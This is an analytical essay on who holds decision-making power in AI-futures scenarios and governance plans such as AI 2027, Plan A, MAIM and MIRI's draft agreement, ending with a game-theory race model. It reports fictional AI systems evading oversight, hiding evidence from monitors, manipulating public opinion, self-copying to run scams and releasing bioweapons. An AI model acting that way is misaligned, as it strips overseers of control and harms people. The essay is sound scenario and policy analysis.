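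The public's later appearances follow a similar pattern. In the race ending, most Americans favour negotiating with China, and the President declines. In the slowdown ending, most voters in the 2028 primaries want AI development to stop, but every candidate promises some mixture of winning the race and staying safe, so these voters have nobody to vote for on the issue they care about most. In May, the government announces superhuman AI, and the public gets a smaller version that has been instructed to improve public sentiment around AI. By September the Vice President, who had been trailing badly, is five points ahead. The scenario also attributes this lead to a peace treaty with China and the release of more information, so the model may not be the only cause. Still, AI systems are by then helping to shape the public opinion that is supposed to restrain them.

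Workers have even less effect on events. In January 2027, OpenBrain spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, and the recordings become training data. In 2028, workers build robot factories while AI systems tell them exactly what to install. The robot economy would grow more slowly without these people, so they pass a test based on speed, but they only carry out decisions made by others. The AI Futures Project estimates that removing all of OpenBrain's own researchers in June 2027 would slow research by 50%, which is close to a deletion test. By September, the researchers can barely follow what is going on.

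Both endings of AI 2027 include mass unemployment and resolve it with the same sentence, changing only the AI's name. Copies of the AI working in government manage the transition "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". This may be a sincere forecast of what superhuman administrators could do. It is also convenient for the plot, because the people with the largest grievance no longer have a reason to resist when their resistance might matter.

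### Other countries

America's allies are uninformed for most of the story. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but defined deployment as external release, so the British government doesn't know about the internal models. In August 2027 the White House gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. After the leak, European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The White House's reasons for acting don't include foreign demands, and the summits have no visible effect on the committee, so all these governments fail the test.

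Russia tries and fails to steal Agent-2, but its propaganda bots help stir up the American public, which gives it a small, indirect part in the backlash. In the slowdown ending, some European leaders call for an independent AI effort but lack the capability. The same ending covers the Middle East, Africa and South America in a single clause, where they "watch uneasily".

Taiwan appears in the scenario as the location of important factories, but no Taiwanese official or executive makes a decision at any point. This is odd because the race would look completely different without those factories. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80% of American AI chips, and Chinese officials repeatedly discuss a blockade or invasion.

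The most successful public protest in *AI 2027* happens in China, at the end of the slowdown story. Around 2030, pro-democracy demonstrations grow into a bloodless coup, with help from drones, and elections follow. The superintelligences in the US and China had been planning this for years, and AI systems sabotage the government's attempts at suppression. Although the wording alone would make the demonstrators look like agents, they are closer to instruments of a plan they presumably don't know about.

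### How AI systems take over the decisions

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems gain power through a series of small permissions, without anyone formally handing it to them. In mid-2027, Agent-3 starts suggesting how OpenBrain should allocate its resources and handle the government. Managers are sceptical at first, but it builds a good record on short-term decisions. Agent-4 runs much of the company day to day, including its cybersecurity. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and makes sure that evidence never appears. By mid-2028, it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has subverted the system meant to monitor it.

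*AI 2027* says that its account of the President losing power to Agent-5 would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials already trust the system, have other things to worry about, and get better advice from it than from anyone else. There is no single moment at which the President loses power, although the scenario suggests that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

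In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs propose in 2029 to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, and both governments accept. Even if there were no President that year, the AIs would still have captured the institutions around the office. Human leaders stay in their posts, but *AI 2027* describes their leadership as a charade. Presidents have no say when Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in 2030, and they are affected like everyone else.

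In the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese delegations at a June 2028 summit rely on AI advisers, which steer the negotiations. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, then secretly offers to betray its own government. Safer-4, the American system, negotiates a treaty with it and reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House. American leaders therefore know what is in the deal they approve. The General Secretary approves a decoy, so he has stopped being a decision-maker two years before the coup.

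Even on the American side, a small group is in charge. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the team's later work, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The slowdown ending is slightly more open than that, because although the committee might keep its power permanently, a divided committee might let Congress take control, and power could then return to the public. Either way, the public's future role depends on what a few committee members want.

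### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over much earlier. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that "one way or another, the USG will be at the helm". He expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading labs to merge, and a coalition of democracies to form. He argues that a startup isn't equipped to run the country's most important defence project, and that only the government could hope to protect it from all-out espionage.

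Aschenbrenner says that the labs will merge "voluntarily", and his quotation marks suggest that the companies will go along with a decision somebody else has made, which makes them instruments. Congress is the subject of an active verb, but its role is to pay for a project whose arrival he treats as settled. In the sentence about the coalition, he doesn't say who forms it, an omission that van Leeuwen calls suppression. Allies might negotiate hard over the terms or simply sign what Washington sends them.

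Aschenbrenner's forecast of who would take charge has done worse than his forecast of the technology. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 most of the technical and infrastructure predictions had come true, had received support or were on track, but there had been no voluntary merger, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. Companies and governments had so far kept more freedom to act differently than Aschenbrenner allowed for, though some of his deadlines run to the end of the decade and he may still be right.

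### Whether slower progress brings in more people

Özcan and colleagues arranged their five futures by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. The web edition, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, explains the second axis as a choice between one dominant actor and several competing ones. The writers therefore assumed part of the answer to "who decides?", but only for developers, and still had to work out what governments and publics would do. Two of the futures deal with an arms race and a rapid takeoff. The other three, Plateau, Big AI and Diplomacy, are enough to show that speed alone doesn't determine how many people have a say.

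Plateau has the slowest progress, and it does bring in new people. Companies run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and small models begin to run on phones. Grassroots groups adapt these models to local languages, and one European country's leading company nearly catches up with its American and Chinese competitors. The two endings differ in whether a huge training run works, which depends on the technology rather than on anyone's decision.

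If the run succeeds, a company called OmniAI later releases a powerful model for anyone to download, with protections against misuse. Civil society groups ask for regulation, but European governments refuse because they depend on open models for public services. A research collective then removes the protections, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The collective easily passes the deletion test. The civil society groups fail it, as do the protesters who later fill major capitals, because nobody can recall a model that is already on the internet.

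In Big AI, systems improve faster than in Plateau but still need human oversight, and fewer people's decisions affect the outcome. Three American companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI. In one ending, the EU tries to strengthen its data protection rules, but weakens its proposal after the companies threaten to withdraw from Europe. The companies make the same threat to American states that propose audits of AI hiring systems. These governments make choices, but the companies would end up just as powerful if we removed them from the scenario, so they are affected parties with respect to the companies' power. Ordinary users have more effect on it because their data improves the leading products and keeps competitors out, though no user intends this or could prevent it alone.

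Diplomacy has the largest cast, though it would have the smallest if cast size depended on the speed of AI progress, because its AI systems are accelerating their own development. The story centres on Nova, an AI agent made by the company FrontierAI, which copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000 from scams before investigators stop it. A digital forensics nonprofit is the first to notice Nova's activity. The US President asks companies to pause further releases, Britain hosts a new international institute, and the EU pledges 35% of the computing power in its new AI data centres to safety research. A company called EthosAI then asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability, including its own.

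In the more hopeful ending, dozens of countries sign a treaty that requires companies to have a licence to build advanced systems. The signatories review the capability limit each year and can raise it by supermajority. They also share the proceeds of a 25% AI tax according to population and development needs. This gives smaller states votes, which they never get in *AI 2027*, although the ending doesn't show any particular small state using one.

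Public pressure is also stronger in Diplomacy, because Özcan and colleagues list it among the scenario's starting assumptions. This fits poorly with their method, which excluded public backlash from the main factors because it was too remote a cause. The web edition also warns that many people underestimate how much societies may resist AI, so the writers evidently thought that the public could matter. In the scenario, millions of people adopt a way of life that avoids AI and begin to influence European policy debates, but the story doesn't show them changing a specific decision.

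A writer can also add decision-makers by changing where the story is set. *Europe 2031* treats European governments as the decision-makers, with branches called Drift and Fight. In *AI 2027*, the same governments hold summits, but nobody in Washington acts on them.

In Citrini Research's February 2026 scenario of AI upending the US economy, workers drive events by spending less when they lose their income, but they don't choose anything. They would pass the deletion test. The nearest of the five roles is "constraint", though it fits imperfectly because workers limit everyone else through their lack of money, which has little to do with their opinions or demands.

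The table classifies actors by their role in how each story ends, so an actor who wins only a minor concession counts as an affected party. For Diplomacy, the table uses the ending with the licensing treaty.

| Actor | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown | Plateau | Big AI | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Decision-makers, then affected parties | Decision-makers | Decision-makers | Decision-makers | Decision-makers |
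| US government | Decision-maker, then affected party | Decision-maker | Decision-maker late in one ending | Decision-maker early, affected party in one ending | Decision-maker |
| Chinese leadership | Decision-maker, then affected party | Decision-maker, then affected party | Decision-maker late in one ending | Affected party | Decision-maker |
| Other governments | Affected parties | Affected parties | Decision-makers in one ending | Affected parties | Decision-makers |
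| Publics | Affected party | Constraint | Affected party | Affected party | Constraint |
| Workers | Affected party, some instruments | Affected party, some instruments | Affected party | Affected party | Affected party |
| AI systems | Decision-makers from late 2027 | Decision-makers alongside a few humans | Instruments | Instruments | Decision-maker once |

Workers have the most uniform row, although the five columns come from only two groups of writers.

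### The argument over everyone else's defences

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made the best-known objection to the choice of actors in *AI 2027*. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he mostly sets aside whether superhuman AI will arrive so soon. He argues that in the race ending, the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same, even though the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if technology moves that fast, other people should have some of it too.

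Buterin works through the biological attack that ends the story. Better ventilation and air filtering might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, tests that detect an infection within hours by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, within his estimate of 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. A good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a strong position and a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that humans would win comfortably.

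Buterin's argument holds only if local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it doesn't persuade people that defence is unnecessary. Meeting these conditions would give many absent or passive actors a role. City governments would choose their own security systems, software developers would find bugs before attackers did, and individuals would have AI assistants loyal to them. Buterin concedes that getting such assistants to everyone in time would be very difficult. As a fallback, he suggests making sure that politicians, civil servants and key programmers have them, which again relies on a fairly small group.

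In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that the technology does advance, but nearly all of it belongs to OpenBrain, DeepCent and their AIs. He imagines the leading companies buying, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028. If the two remaining powers make a deal, "the whole rest of the world gets cut out". He admits that, as far as he remembers, the scenario doesn't say this, and that it is his own picture of what happens in the background.

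That admission matters for anyone assigning roles, because the race ending shows other countries doing nothing effective but doesn't explain why they couldn't. Kokotajlo's explanation is coherent, and similar mergers happen in the slowdown ending. But it means the writers assumed the most important fact about most of the world's governments and companies and didn't write it down.

He also gives replies that don't depend on mergers. He thinks a defender whose AI is six months behind would probably lose. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no trustworthy assistants to distribute. He argues that protecting a country's networks wouldn't be enough either. France, for example, would also have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski adds that even hundreds of AI companies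 might not help if they all trained their systems on similar data with similar methods.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, is more hopeful. He argues that an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so being six months behind might not be fatal. If several AI systems were plotting, one might also inform on the others for a reward, though Lukas Finnveden doubts that humans would offer enough to tempt it. The disagreement is largely about how long a lead lasts and whether rival AIs would cooperate. Buterin's case gets stronger as development gets slower, and Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defence. Kokotajlo also shares Buterin's worry about building a single dominant AI, and says that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-writers were under pressure to keep short.

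Davidson also suggests that OpenBrain's staff could test their AI by asking it for the 50 best defensive projects and comparing its list with one from human experts, since a suspicious omission might expose it. Kokotajlo replies that many people today don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, but they can't agree on whether the company is behaving badly or just differently from how they would like, so they never build enough consensus to force a change. He thinks OpenBrain's employees would have the same trouble with their AI. Finnveden objects that a few nonprofits might achieve little, but most of civil society and the US government acting together would have a substantial effect on OpenAI. Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead writer, accepts this. He therefore thinks that outsiders have some power in principle but would fail to agree in time.

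Another critic, in the *AGI probably not 2027* discussion, finds the executive branch's foresight in the scenario implausible, but admits that anger about American tariffs may be affecting the commenter's own judgement. If the criticism is right, the White House might miss some of the decisions it makes in the scenario, and OpenBrain would decide even more.

Outsiders get more of a response in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story from the AI Futures Project. After months of anger about unemployment and suicide, news of deaths involving an AI model sets off protests in several states. The company withdraws the model at once. Congress passes a long-debated bill that makes AI companies hand over their most advanced models for national security tests, and approves $1.5 billion for safety research. The protesters' role is unclear, since the deaths might have been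 enough without them. Still, Congress passes a law that binds the companies, whereas in *AI 2027* it sends subpoenas and later a few payments to displaced workers.

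## Whom strategic plans and draft agreements ask to act

A scenario writer has to guess who will make the decisions, but someone writing a plan can ask anyone to act, including voters, unions or the Dutch parliament. Even so, *Superintelligence Strategy*, MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A all give the main roles to the most powerful governments, chiefly those of the United States and China. The plans differ more in what they offer everyone else.

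An actor might get a vote, a veto, a place in the discussions, a duty, a payment or nothing. A vote or veto gives it some control over what happens, while a place in the discussions only lets it be heard. Even a large payment can leave the recipient with no say in whether the money continues.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that one state will get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others, or will lose control of its system while trying. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that rivals wouldn't wait for either disaster. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works roughly like this:

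1. Each superpower watches the other's most advanced AI projects.
2. If one of them seems to be making a bid for dominance, the other sabotages the project, with methods that range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.
3. Because both sides expect this, neither makes the bid.

The three writers present MAIM as a condition that superpowers are already in, which explains why they chose these actors, since states can sabotage each other's projects without anyone's permission. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see more of what happens in data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. Ordinary people figure in the last recommendation only as people to keep out of the way of an attack.

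The rest of the strategy relies on more actors. All countries have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, so Hendrycks and his co-authors borrow from the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, while companies would protect their models from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. The strategy therefore gives smaller states a duty and makes companies help carry out security policy. Governments would also compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and by making more chips at home.

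Deterrence leaves out nearly everyone. The standoff would work the same way if the two superpowers were the only countries. This makes it easy to start, since nobody has to negotiate a treaty, but it also means nobody else has a chance to object.

### Agreeing to stop

Under MAIM, both sides can build anything that doesn't provoke an attack. ControlAI and MIRI instead want governments to stop the most dangerous work, because both organisations think a superintelligence could kill everyone regardless of who built it.

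*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) divides its plan into three phases. In the first, Safety, national governments ban the development of superintelligence for 20 years. They also license the largest training runs and outlaw systems that can improve other AI systems or break out of the environments they run in. In Stability, governments sign a treaty and set up a commission to oversee the limits, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal, all meant to outlast changes of leadership. In Flourishing, scientists, who by then understand AI much better, build powerful systems that stay under human control.

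Any government can begin the first phase at home, so Norway's parliament, for example, is among those asked to act. But a Norwegian ban wouldn't slow the development of superintelligence unless the countries with the leading companies passed one too.

In MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition whose members limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer. Because the members don't trust each other, they verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how the owners use them. The halt lasts until development can continue without the risk of catastrophe, and people keep the AI applications they already have in the meantime. The only workers with a specific duty are AI researchers, who must give up the prohibited research.

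Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft, acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that the powers needed to enforce a halt could help authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. MIRI's researchers had considered other possibilities, including a US national project to win the race, light regulation like today's, and mutual sabotage, but preferred an internationally coordinated halt.

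A smaller state would join a coalition led by two much larger ones, and its main obligation would be to prevent forbidden training on its territory. If it had enough chips and researchers, it might be able to ask for something in return for joining, because a halt fails if such a country stays outside it. Most governments don't have the chips or the researchers.

### Slowing down together

The AI Futures Project has a less absolute aim. According to Axios, its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but think they can delay it until the world is ready. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says loss of control over AI systems worries him most, followed by extreme concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists and other weak actors.

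Plan A begins with an American president who, in about 2028 or 2029, decides that racing is too dangerous. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains much of the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The president proposes joint regulation to China, and the Chinese government accepts.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
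3. The chips go into data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect.
4. The two governments raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time and by the same amount, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts.
5. Huge numbers of these expert-level systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If they haven't solved it, the pause can continue.
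6. In about 2040, governments give AI systems they have come to trust the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy.

To discourage either side from breaking the deal, all computing power added after the signing has to be easy for the other side to destroy. For example, the US might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a war. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM, except that both governments agree to make themselves vulnerable.

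Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and in the scenario the American economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

The US government is the only actor in the scenario that doesn't need a motive. Alexander explains that the writers decided America would make only good choices, while other countries behave realistically, including trying to thwart America when they have reason to. The writers therefore need to give China a reason to consent, and they argue that an enforced tie would suit it because it is behind. Chinese companies would also get to see how American ones train their models, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession, though the US would keep its advantage in computing power.

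Kokotajlo has since become more interested in having the US regulate its own companies first, which requires only one government to act, and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that a US slowdown would slow China too.

### Who would have a say in the deal

In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments bring most major countries into the Consortium over a year or two. Kokotajlo says the two governments would consult other countries from the start, and that every country with a significant AI programme or part of the chip supply chain needs to take part. He also admits that the writers "sort of handwave over" how the negotiations go and how much power each country ends up with.

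Alexander more bluntly describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He doesn't think their participation is strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, but he considers it a nice gesture.

An episode set in 2031 shows how the Consortium makes decisions. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Because companies have to publish their research, people around the world notice and argue about it. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two leaders, who threaten and shout at each other by phone until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban, provided the US adopts one too. The AI Futures Project describes the general rule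 as a ban on whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

This probably doesn't count as giving smaller states a vote. An ordinary vote is useful to a weak country because it doesn't depend on clout. If votes do depend on clout, Bolivia's would count for little because its AI industry is small.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half an agreement, because it explains in detail how each government could destroy the other's computers but includes almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. International agreements usually limit the use of brute force, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure tries to do. The essay also doubts that the two sides could agree on a procedure. If only the US and China vote, they can deadlock, and if other countries vote too, each of the two has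 to accept that it might lose.

In a later comment, the essay's writer adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Evidence that a rival's AI was about to run out of control would probably come from experts who disagreed with each other. This is at least as serious a problem for MAIM. Those experts would also have a larger role than either plan seems to account for, because their opinion could determine whether a government attacks.

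A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement, in which governments see each other's research and handle disputes case by case, would be a big improvement on the present. The member added that the team would welcome proposals for a better procedure. This answer is reasonable for the US and China, which could each fall back on a threat. Smaller states couldn't, so a fixed procedure is most of what they would gain politically from joining.

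Alexander writes that the companies and factories that matter are in the US, China, or "client states kept on very short leashes", so controlling the chip supply should be easy. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. Friedman makes the same complaint about Canada and Mongolia, which appear in the plan as convenient pieces of land.

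Plan A could not control new chips without Taiwan's factories, so Taiwan passes the deletion test, yet the plan treats it as an instrument. Some evidence supports Alexander, because a system similar to the proposed licensing of chip sales already exists and chipmakers comply with it. But those rules keep chips away from China, whereas Plan A would let Chinese inspectors help audit the factories. It is hard to imagine a Taiwanese government agreeing to that just because someone in Washington asked.

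### What citizens would get from Plan A

Plan A offers the public more money than any of the other plans. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work. The government sells permits for computing power and robots and pays the proceeds out as a citizens' dividend. According to Alexander, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Workers receive the same dividend as everyone else and have no separate say in how quickly machines replace them.

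Kokotajlo recognizes that citizens need power as well as a payment. One of his worries about job loss is that governments will have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The plan therefore includes measures to strengthen democracy, such as AI forecasters that help voters judge policies. In the scenario, voters also press politicians to answer questions under newly invented, reliable lie detectors. Alexander credits voters with adopting the dividend, which would make them decision-makers about how the country shares its wealth. Governments still decide on the deal with China, the pause and the transfer of control over nuclear weapons.

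The public could also see how companies train their most powerful models. Anyone could look at the published records, or buy computing time and run experiments on the same systems that company researchers use. The AI Futures Project proposes this because a few officials would otherwise have to rely on experts employed by the companies they were regulating. In the 2031 episode, this openness lets outsiders raise the alarm, although they can't stop the research themselves.

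The same system would give governments a clear view of the public. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A caps the worldwide computing power for fully private AI use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip). The cap is 100 million for partly private use and 100 billion for use with no promise that companies will delete the data. If companies used the full allowance, only about one-millionth of the total would be fully private, which would leave little privacy in a world where people do nearly everything with AI. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan would still work with a far larger private share, and that surveillance could be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI without a deal.

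Another commenter makes a more general objection: any group of governments and companies strong enough to carry out a plan that protects the public could also carry it out without the protections. The commenter asks why China would insist on privacy for users. The objection seems right about privacy, which neither government needs in order to check on the other. Public access to research is only a little safer, since official auditors could verify the deal without it, and the AI Futures Project considers such an arrangement workable, though worse. Citizens would have to defend both protections through domestic politics, which is easier in some signatory countries than in others.

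### A framework centred on the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's framework includes from the start all the countries that Plan A brings in later. Its contributors come from many countries, but the members of its writing group are all from the World Internet Conference and Chinese research institutions. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the AI company MiniMax, several telecoms companies, Chinese state media and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, but no trade union.

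The framework deals with a wider range of dangers than the other plans, from deepfakes and cybercrime to AI systems escaping human control. It also treats two political problems as dangers in their own right: countries are making incompatible rules, and poorer ones have little influence over any of them. The proposed remedy has several parts:

1. The UN General Assembly gives a mandate to a new platform for AI safety and governance.
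2. The UN's scientific panel on AI helps to identify risks and sort them by seriousness.
3. Technical experts discuss routine risks, and national leaders deal with the gravest ones.
4. Reviewers assess whether countries are keeping their commitments and publish the results.
5. In an emergency, governments jointly suspend dangerous research or block a deployment.

The framework doesn't specify who could order the emergency suspension. Enforcement would depend at first on reputation, because countries that broke their commitments would look bad in the published assessments. Binding conventions might follow later. Governments that care a lot about winning an AI race may not worry much about a poor assessment.

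The wording is firmest for governments and companies. Governments "should assume the primary responsibility" and are to write laws, certify high-risk systems and monitor them. Companies must disclose information about their systems and accept audits. International organisations coordinate and check on governments, and research institutions provide independent tests. The public can give feedback or monitor policies without a new framework. Workers have no duties or rights of their own in this arrangement.

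"Essential oversight forces" is mostly just a title, but one of the framework's proposals could give the public real power. The framework calls for binding ways to resolve disputes among governments, companies, research institutions and the public. If a group of citizens could bring a case against a company and win an enforceable ruling, it would have more power than the public has in any of the other plans. But the main precedent the framework cites is the World Trade Organization's dispute system, where only member governments can bring cases. Whether the public would gain anything depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

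Smaller states would do much better, with an equal vote in the General Assembly on the platform's mandate and lighter obligations if they had fewer resources. Countries that met agreed targets would also get development funds, shared technology and perhaps debt relief. The stated reason is legitimacy. A system in which one kind of actor writes all the rules would lose public trust and cope badly with complicated risks, and nearly every government already belongs to the UN.

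The framework also suits Chinese interests. It repeatedly criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and a UN forum would reduce American influence. Still, a country left out of every other AI initiative might reasonably prefer a plan that gives it a vote over one that doesn't, even if the first is self-interested.

### The companies' own rules

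Frontier labs also publish safety strategies, which are usually addressed mainly to the company itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, reviewed seven companies' safety strategies in July 2025. None of the companies had presented a plan for aligning or controlling its AI that included a numerical estimate of the chance of success. The reviewers found no official strategy documents for two of the seven, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

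The other five had safety frameworks, which work in much the same way. Under each framework, the company regularly tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model crosses a threshold in a high-risk area, the company has to add protections against misuse and theft. In their frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also commit to pausing development or deployment if the protections aren't good enough. The review mentions no such commitment in xAI's draft.

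The review describes all five frameworks as voluntary, so nobody outside the company could use them to stop a release. The company runs or commissions the tests, decides whether the protections are adequate, and can rewrite the policy. By mid-2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all published revised versions. Many revisions may be improvements, and a rule that never changed would soon be useless in this field. But an outsider who relied on a particular promise would have no way to keep it in force. A government could still stop a release, but only under its own laws.

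Research teams inside companies have a similar problem. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would use a lot of computing power to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one. OpenAI disbanded it the following year, after both of its leaders left.

Some company documents ask others to act. Anthropic describes a scenario in which it finds that AI safety may be unsolvable. Its role would then be to provide evidence of this and "push for halting AI progress", so somebody else would be the decision-maker. OpenAI raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for releasing models openly, partly because large institutions with AI could then keep smaller bad actors in check. Open release gives many more organisations a role, but it is very hard to reverse.

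### What each plan offers, and why

The table shows only the roles each plan offers. It leaves out rights people already have, such as voting in national elections, and pressure they might apply uninvited.

| Plan | Who must act | Publics | Workers | Smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Superpower governments | No vote or seat | No vote or seat | Duty to help keep AI from terrorists |
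| *A Narrow Path* | National governments, then treaty bodies | No vote or seat | No vote or seat | Seat for signatories, with duties |
| MIRI's draft agreement | US and Chinese governments, then other members | Continued use of existing AI | Duty on AI researchers to stop banned work | Membership, with duties |
| Plan A | US president, then Chinese government | Payment, and access to research | Same payment as everyone else | Seat, payment, and a vote weighted by clout |
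| World Internet Conference framework | All governments, through the UN | Monitoring role, and perhaps a way to bring disputes | Nothing separate | Vote, seat and payment |
| Company frameworks | The company | Nothing | Duty on staff to carry out the policy | Nothing |

No plan gives a veto to the public, to workers or to any single smaller state. Only the superpowers and the companies can block something, the superpowers through sabotage or mutually assured compute destruction and the companies by holding back their own products. Plans written for middle powers ask more of them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for example, urges them to act before they become too dependent on the US and China.

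The writers give two main reasons for their choices. MIRI and the AI Futures Project choose governments that control chips and leading companies, because nobody else could enforce a limit on AI training. The World Internet Conference chooses its participants more for legitimacy. Two governments could act quickly, but they would be acting on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it. Involving 193 governments would represent nearly everyone, but negotiations might not finish before superintelligence arrives.

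Kokotajlo also thinks Plan A could win support because almost everyone would be safer with it. That includes ordinary Americans, soldiers, employees of AI companies, and people in Britain, India, Russia and China, who he thinks should all be frightened of what a few people could do with superintelligence. He thinks the president and the heads of the AI companies are the hardest to persuade, since they might hope to control superintelligence themselves. Yet Plan A can't begin until the president agrees to it.

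## Who gets a seat in race models and tabletop exercises

Plan A could be vague about how much power most countries would have in the deal, but a game designer has to be more definite. A model in game theory starts with a list of players, the options open to each one, and what each gets from every combination of choices. A tabletop exercise, in which people act as governments, companies or others through an unfolding scenario, needs a person for every role. Actors who aren't on the list can still matter, but only as a number in a formula, a roll of the dice or a ruling by the person in charge. The list therefore shows who counts as a decision-maker in a game, whereas a reader of a scenario has to work it out.

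### A race with nobody outside it

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model works like this:

1. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and *μ* (the Greek letter mu). If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides who wins. If it is small, cutting corners does.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
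3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 - *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 - *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

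Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal:

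*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the calculated safety level is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With maximum enmity and *μ* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

Knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. At maximum enmity, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

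| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

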